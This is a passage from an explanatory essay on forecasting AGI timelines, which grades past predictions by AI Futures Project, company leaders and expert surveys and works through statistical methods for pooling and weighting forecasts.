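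A median forecast can turn out to be 28 years late without being a bad forecast, since it leaves a 50% chance for all the earlier years combined. Its quality depends on how much probability the forecasters gave to such an early solution. If each group thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over 29 years is about 2.4% a year, or just under 5% by November 2026. On the same assumption, LEAP's 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, or roughly 8% from mid-2025 to November 2026.

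Both groups had therefore considered the event quite unlikely before it happened. Todd did no better, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI also solved many other well-known problems in the same half-year, so these misses are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single surprise of this size would be.

Some forecasts also proved too optimistic. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records that the forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though McLau's date was still decades closer than the researchers'.

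### AI 2027, graded by its makers

The AI Futures Project put many specific predictions in AI 2027, partly so that it could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

Results varied widely across the measures behind the total. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

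The result also depends on the method of averaging. Combining the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the apparent improvement since February may come from dropping an inaccurate prediction.

The group also listed predictions that had failed by then. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. The biggest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor measure.

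The forecasters graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution about the score. Still, few published scenarios are specific enough to grade, and events running 10–30% slower than predicted is a strong result for such an aggressive scenario. The score applies only to the scenario, which showed the future the forecasters thought most likely, and not to their median forecasts, which were later.

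Lifland's record also shows how hard it is to learn from a forecast's score. In April 2025 the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate, and he again added time to the model's date. Three months later, he moved his forecast sharply earlier because of METR's report.

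### What company leaders predicted

AI company leaders make many forecasts that name a date, often in interviews and without probabilities. Most of the table's entries come from jessicata's list. The first entry for Altman comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). SmarterX, a business website, reports Amodei's 2026 forecast.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
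|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | 2026 | Correct |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Too cautious |
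| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, 2025 | AI that can act over unlimited periods | End of 2026 | Very likely to miss |
| Amodei, early 2026 | AI does most or all of what software engineers do | Within 6–12 months | Likely to miss |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI | January 2029 | Open |

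People disagreed about what Amodei meant by his forecast about code. Counting lines is easy but not very informative, since a simple program can print millions of them. Jessicata judges the forecast false on a more useful reading, in which it refers to 90% of the code that companies put to use. A commenter linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

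Amodei's 2026 forecast has the same ambiguity. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people are still involved in most changes, so AI does not do most of the company's engineers' work. Altman has since conceded that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*.

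In October 2026, Todd reached a more favourable verdict, finding that almost everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". Forecasters would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

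By contrast, only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger came true, which was that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, and bold claims fail more often than modest ones. One of its misses, Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, dates from long before the current boom. jessicata also found that most settled predictions about 2025 had been too optimistic, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot.

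Todd's selection also favours the leaders because much of his comparison rests on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, the areas where AI did best. The clearest failures on the other lists are about jobs and everyday work. A leader who is nearly right about the next model's test scores can still be badly wrong about how AI affects office work.

The scores also depend on the period measured. Todd scored 18 months that ended with a burst of progress. The same leaders would have looked worse at the end of 2025, when many forecasters were moving their AGI dates later. AI 2027's score rose from 65% to 70–90% over roughly the same months. If progress had slowed in 2026, today's small delays could have become large.

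Todd's allowance is also generous, since it multiplies the promised time by one to three. Tripling Amodei's six-month forecast for AI to write 90% of code gives 18 months, which ended in September 2026. The next month, Google DeepMind put AI's share of its own production code at more than 75%, so even the longer deadline may have been too short there. Tripling Musk's forecast of about one year for an AI smarter than any human moves the deadline to late 2027. The allowance is useful for planning, but it is a weak test of forecasters because it can postpone judgement on a failed forecast by two years.

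Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei predicting in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which was one to three years away. Applying the correction, which multiplies that time by one to three, gives a date between 2026 and about 2034. That is much earlier than LEAP's 2050, but nobody knows whether a correction drawn from six-month forecasts works for longer ones.

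### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well does not necessarily know when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI split the AI Digest forecasters into those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI points out that long timelines can come from thinking benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, as well as from expecting slow progress on benchmarks. The result is surprising only in the second case. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about what benchmark gains mean for AGI. If both would have forecast 2025's scores equally well, those scores don't favor either view over the other (the likelihood ratio is 1).

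The comparison covers one year and a handful of related benchmarks, and nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040, so it is weak evidence about people who expect AGI in 2050 or later. The larger errors by LEAP and the superforecasters are better evidence, since people who expected slow progress on benchmarks have been wrong. Anyone whose late AGI date depended on that expectation should move it earlier, though someone who always expected high scores with little practical effect has less reason to change.

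Evidence about practical effects is mixed. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would expect from METR's chart or AI 2027. But revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful, grew faster than even the optimistic AI Digest forecasters expected. Revenue growth also has other causes, such as falling prices and heavy marketing, so it is an imprecise measure of how close AI is to replacing office workers.

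Some forecasts of AGI itself can be scored in the next few years, though the results may not settle the argument. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects critics to declare short timelines discredited if 2027 passes without AGI. He compares this to the 2016 US election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, he argues, Silver should have lost only a little credibility.

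Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a missed forecast should lower our confidence in a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and another gives it 5%. The odds that the first forecaster has the better view of AI should roughly halve (0.50/0.95) if TED-AI doesn't arrive by then, and rise tenfold if it does.

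## Methods for combining the two sources

A forecaster who uses both expert surveys and company evidence needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the forecast date by decades. The same is true within a single survey, because the organisers have to combine hundreds of answers to publish one date.

### How a survey becomes one curve

In AI Impacts' survey, each respondent gives only three points. A typical answer about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023 was a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski explains the two steps that turn such answers into a headline year.

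The first step is to fit a curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided bell curves whose two adjustable parameters are enough to match two points exactly, but not three. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

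The next step, pooling the responses, matters much more. For each year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from respondents' curves. Averaging the years respondents gave would be useless, because a few gave enormous numbers. When respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

Adamczewski pools forecasts by taking the median, which gives the same curve whether one uses the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. The few people who expect AI very soon raise the average curve in early years, and the few who think it may never come lower it in later years. These small groups have little effect on the median, so its curve starts lower and ends higher than the average.

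| Question | Pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (full automation of labor) | Average | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from the same 2023 survey. Adamczewski merged the two questions because he regards them as two wordings of one question, and because people who see both dates tend to quote the one they like. He looked at 20 papers citing the survey and found seven that gave a date. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

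A pooled curve can also hide a split among respondents by showing a middle estimate that few of them hold. When asked whether labor would be fully automated by 2080 or 2100, many were nearly certain it would be and many others were nearly certain it would not.

### Averaging two probabilities

Suppose a survey implies a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and a forecast based on company evidence gives 60%. The simple average is 32.5%.

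Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts back:

√(0.05/0.95 × 0.60/0.40) = √(0.053 × 1.5) = 0.28, which is a probability of 0.28/1.28, or about 22%.

The geometric mean of odds responds more to extreme numbers than the simple average does. If the survey implied 0.5% instead of 5%, the simple average would barely change, falling to 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 8%. That larger drop is appropriate if the people who said 0.5% had good reason to be ten times as doubtful, but not if they typed a small number to mean "no".

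Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on AI Impacts' data because many respondents' curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the pooled probability zero. Capping the extreme answers avoids this, but the result then depends on the cap. He found that limiting all answers to between 10% and 90% before taking the geometric mean gives roughly the same curve as the simple average. He considers that a drastic correction, since the survey itself asked people about 10% and 90% probabilities.

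The better rule depends on why the two forecasts disagree. If one is based on the right view of AI progress and the other on a wrong one, and nobody knows which is which, the chance of AGI by 2030 is the simple average of the two probabilities. If both are rough estimates from the same evidence by people who broadly agree on how AI progresses, averaging the odds makes more sense. The disagreement between LEAP and the AI Futures Project seems to come more from different views of how AI progresses.

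A forecaster who uses the simple average also has to update the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose a new result is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the 5% forecast rises to 14% and the 60% forecast to 82%, and their simple average is 48%. But applying the same ratio directly to the original average of 32.5% gives 59%. The two answers differ because the 60% forecast had, in effect, given the new result twice the probability that the 5% forecast had. It should therefore now get two thirds of the weight, which makes the average of the updated forecasts 59% too. The geometric mean of odds gives 46% whether the forecaster updates before or after combining.

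### Extremizing

Some forecasters push a pooled probability further from 50%, which is called extremizing. They do this because people with different evidence might each be more confident if they shared it. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. Someone who saw both pieces would square the 7-to-3 odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, which would be right if both people had read the same article.

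How much to extremize depends on how much information the forecasters share. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar build a model of pooling around this idea, in which people's forecasts differ because they know different things.

Extremizing, a common method, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 would lower the 22% forecast of AGI by 2030 to 13%. This assumes that someone with no evidence would say 50%, which is a strange starting point for AGI within a few years. If the starting point were 10%, the same power would raise the forecast to 31%, because extremizing moves a forecast further from its starting point. Forecasters who disagree about the starting point may therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower the forecast.

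Extremizing also magnifies any error the whole group shares. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal was already far too low, and extremizing it by the same power would have lowered it to 0.4%. AGI forecasters mostly react to the same few companies' releases, so there is little reason to extremize their forecasts.

### Evidence counted twice

Survey respondents follow the news. If their answers already reflect a demonstration, a forecaster who starts from their median and then updates on the demonstration counts it twice.

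LEAP's spring survey shows how hard it is to keep the two sources separate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey launched on 20 April. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that was twice as long. Only some panelists could have used the new estimate, so the panel's median reflects it to an unknown degree.

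Evidence that appeared after a survey closed, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is safer to add to the survey's forecast. A forecaster should still add only the part the panelists did not expect, because a panelist who expected AI to speed up research in 2026 had already allowed for some of what METR found.

Overlap also affects forecasts based on company evidence. Besides its model's output, the AI Futures Project publishes what Lifland and colleagues call "all-things-considered" forecasts, which can take into account anything the forecasters know, including survey results. Averaging such a forecast with a survey may therefore count the survey twice.

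In principle, the forecaster should add up the evidence behind both sources and subtract the shared part once. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this problem for a decision maker whose experts' opinions depend on shared information. In practice, the forecaster can't fully identify the shared part, because nobody can list everything that a panel of several hundred people had read.

Shared information also limits how much a large survey can reveal. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where m experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

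k = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 respondents in AI Impacts' latest round would be worth about ten independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth two, and surveying another million people would not raise that number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the value of each further source can fall rapidly when sources are dependent.

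The correlation here is between people's errors. Respondents whose dates differ by a century can still all be too late because they underestimated the same thing. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. Yet they treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods differ, but much of the same news influenced their results.

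### Weighting two correlated estimates

In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for averaging two forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the subject, explains that their weights minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. If the survey's typical error is a, the typical error of the forecast based on demonstrations is b, and the correlation between the errors is r, the survey's weight is

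w = (b² − r·a·b) / (a² + b² − 2·r·a·b),

and the demonstrations get the rest.

AGI forecasts are easier to combine as logarithms of the number of years from now, because being wrong by a factor of two is a similar mistake at 4 years and at 24. Suppose a survey's median is 24 years, as LEAP's was, with an error of 0.9 in natural logarithms. This means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of 2.5 of 24, or between 10 and 59 years. Suppose a forecast based on demonstrations has a median of 4 years and an error of 0.6, which makes the corresponding range 2 to 7 years. With a correlation of 0.5,

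w = (0.36 − 0.27) / (0.81 + 0.36 − 0.54) = 0.09 / 0.63 = 14%.

The combined median is 24^0.14 × 4^0.86, or about 5 years. If the error of the demonstration-based forecast is 1.2 instead of 0.6, the survey gets 77% of the weight and the combined median is about 16 years.

| Error of the survey | Error of the demonstrations | Correlation | Weight on the survey | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
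| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 31% | 7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14% | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −24% | Under 3 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 77% | 16 years |

Both forecasts stay the same throughout the table, so the results differ only because of the assumed errors and correlation. Nobody can measure these, because no AGI forecast has yet come true. The LEAP panel's 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065, give some guidance on the survey's error. They imply a value of 0.7 to 0.9, but this reflects only how uncertain the panelists think they are. The true error also includes the effects of wording and of whom the organisers asked.

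The survey can get a negative weight if the two errors are highly correlated and the survey's is larger. A late survey date then suggests that a shared error has made both forecasts too late, so the best estimate is earlier than either. This reasoning would be sound if the correlation were known exactly. But Robert Winkler found in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources, so a forecaster who is guessing the correlation should treat a negative weight as zero.

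The size of the disagreement between the two forecasts is a check on the assumed errors. With errors of 0.9 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would differ by a factor of six or more in only about one case in 40. When they differ by that much, at least one error is probably larger than assumed, or one source is biased. Raising the demonstrations' error to 1.2 would make such a gap occur in about one case in ten. *Forecast combinations* notes that the weighted average is unbiased if the individual forecasts are, but AI Impacts' wording experiments give good reason to doubt that surveys are unbiased.

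In other fields, Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly in practice, and simple averages repeatedly beat more sophisticated methods, according to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026). Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one explanation, which is that the gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones is often smaller than the error from estimating them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

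These findings support equal weights as a default for AGI, but less strongly than in economics. Economists can check weights against many past outcomes, and they seldom have to combine forecasts that differ by a factor of six. When forecasts are this far apart, the result of equal weighting also depends on how they are averaged. Averaging 4 and 24 years directly gives 14 years, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 10.

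A forecaster can also keep both forecasts alive instead of merging them into one peak. This means giving each a 50% chance of being the right one and averaging their probabilities for every year. With errors of 0.9 and 0.6, the results are very different:

| Method | 25% within | 50% within | 75% within | Chance that AGI is over 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with the formula | 3.5 years | 5 years | 8 years | 1% |
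| Averaging the probabilities | 4 years | 8 years | 24 years | 29% |

The formula assumes that both sources are noisy measurements of the same quantity, so the merged forecast is more confident than either. That assumption fits two thermometer readings better than two forecasts based on different theories of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to examine the model of technological change behind each forecast rather than average the forecasts as independent points. Averaging the probabilities is closer to that advice because it preserves the possibility that the survey is right and AGI is decades away.

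### Bringing an old survey up to date

A survey is partly out of date by the time it is published. The simplest correction is to subtract the years that have passed since respondents answered. In December 2024, respondents to AI Impacts' latest round put HLMI 18 years away, so their date is now 16 years away.

The forecaster should also remove the probability that respondents gave to those years. If F(t) is the survey's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and it has not arrived yet, the corrected probability is

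(F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now)).

If the 2023 respondents' forecast gave HLMI about an 8% chance of arriving before the end of 2026, and it doesn't arrive by then, their 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 falls to 42/92, or 46%. This correction alone makes the forecast slightly later.

Milestones that arrived early have the opposite effect. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem and, VentureBeat reports, 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals. AI did both in about three years.

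One way to adjust for this is to measure how fast events move compared with the forecast, then divide the forecast times by that pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for AI 2027, which describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the 65% pace they first measured, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At the 75% pace they measured later, it would happen between roughly mid-2027 and late 2028. They warn that the true dates could be later, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

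If a survey expected slower progress than occurred, the pace is above 1. Suppose AI has moved 1.5 times as fast as AI Impacts' 2024 respondents expected. If that continues, the 18 years they expected until HLMI become 12, and it arrives around the end of 2036 instead of 2042. If the extra speed was temporary, AI made three years' worth of expected progress in the last two years, but the remaining 15 years' worth will still take 15 years, so the date moves only to 2041.

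The hard part is estimating how fast AI is moving relative to the survey's forecasts. Based on the Millennium Prize forecast alone, it seems to be moving nine times as fast as expected, which would have brought HLMI by the middle of 2026. But strikingly early arrivals are a biased sample, because early milestones can be counted as soon as they arrive, while late ones can't be counted until their forecast dates have passed. A fairer method is to add up the probabilities that respondents gave to every milestone on the list arriving by now, then compare the total with the number that did. Milestones that resemble the remaining work should count for more, since progress in mathematics, for example, is weak evidence of how soon robots will do laundry.

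The survey's history provides a rough check. According to Portfolio.hu, the HLMI date moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, or about 2.4 years earlier for each year that passed. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 2037. This is an estimate of what researchers would say if surveyed today, not necessarily of when HLMI will arrive.

A forecaster who has used a milestone to update the survey should not use it again as a demonstration. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the Riemann proof raises a 20% forecast to 27% if counted once and to 36% if counted twice. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to list the evidence and assign each item to one source. The mathematical milestones could go to the survey, which had questions about them, and METR's assessment of Anthropic could go to the company evidence.

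A forecast based on demonstrations often can't be separated in this way, because its author has already taken everything into account. Updating the survey then makes it more current but a less independent check on the companies, because it shares more evidence with that forecast. The correlation between the survey and the forecast should therefore be higher. In the example with errors of 0.9 and 0.6, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the survey's weight, from 14% to 7%.

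### Weighting by past accuracy

It seems natural to give more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate. The best-known system for doing this comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, they give three figures, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Each expert gets one score for calibration, meaning how well these probabilities match the results, and another for how narrow their ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is too poor.

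If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one correct answer should fall below the expert's low estimate and about one above the high estimate. Suppose the questions asked when AI would reach 20 milestones, and six arrived before the expert's low estimate. That expert would probably lose all influence over the combined forecast.

Cooke's method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one. For AGI, the available test questions are about benchmarks, revenue and other things that can be settled within a year or two. People who forecast early HLMI dates and people who forecast late ones did about equally well on such questions for 2025, so the method would have given the two groups similar weights and would not have helped settle their disagreement about HLMI.

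A simpler scheme weights each forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose the forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance had given AI an 8% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by now, and the forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance had put the chance of a solution at 30%. If their weights were equal before the proof, they become 21% and 79% after it, and the combined forecast rises from 32.5% to 48%. Updating that forecast again on the proof as a demonstration would count it twice here too.

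Based on Todd's comparison of forecasts, company leaders would get the most weight, AI experts less and superforecasters the least, but a test that ended in 2025 would have favoured the leaders less.

Many people therefore choose weights by judgement. In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed published AI timelines and combined them, weighting each by how much its staff trusted it. That exercise is now mainly of historical interest because most of the forecasts predate ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours later compared the year by which each of five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving: 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for a team of superforecasters called Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for superforecasters surveyed in 2022. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the review, puts some weight on all of them and concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility.

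A formula would add little to that conclusion, because the five groups used different definitions and made their forecasts between 2022 and 2025. The groups also overlap: Lifland helps lead Samotsvety and co-wrote AI 2027, so anyone who counted both as separate votes for an early date would count some of his opinions twice.

Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI, and that there is "no empirical basis for weighting them". This makes little difference to LEAP's AGI date, because the medians of its experts and superforecasters are only three years apart. The weighting between LEAP and people working from inside evidence matters more, but there is no track record to base it on.
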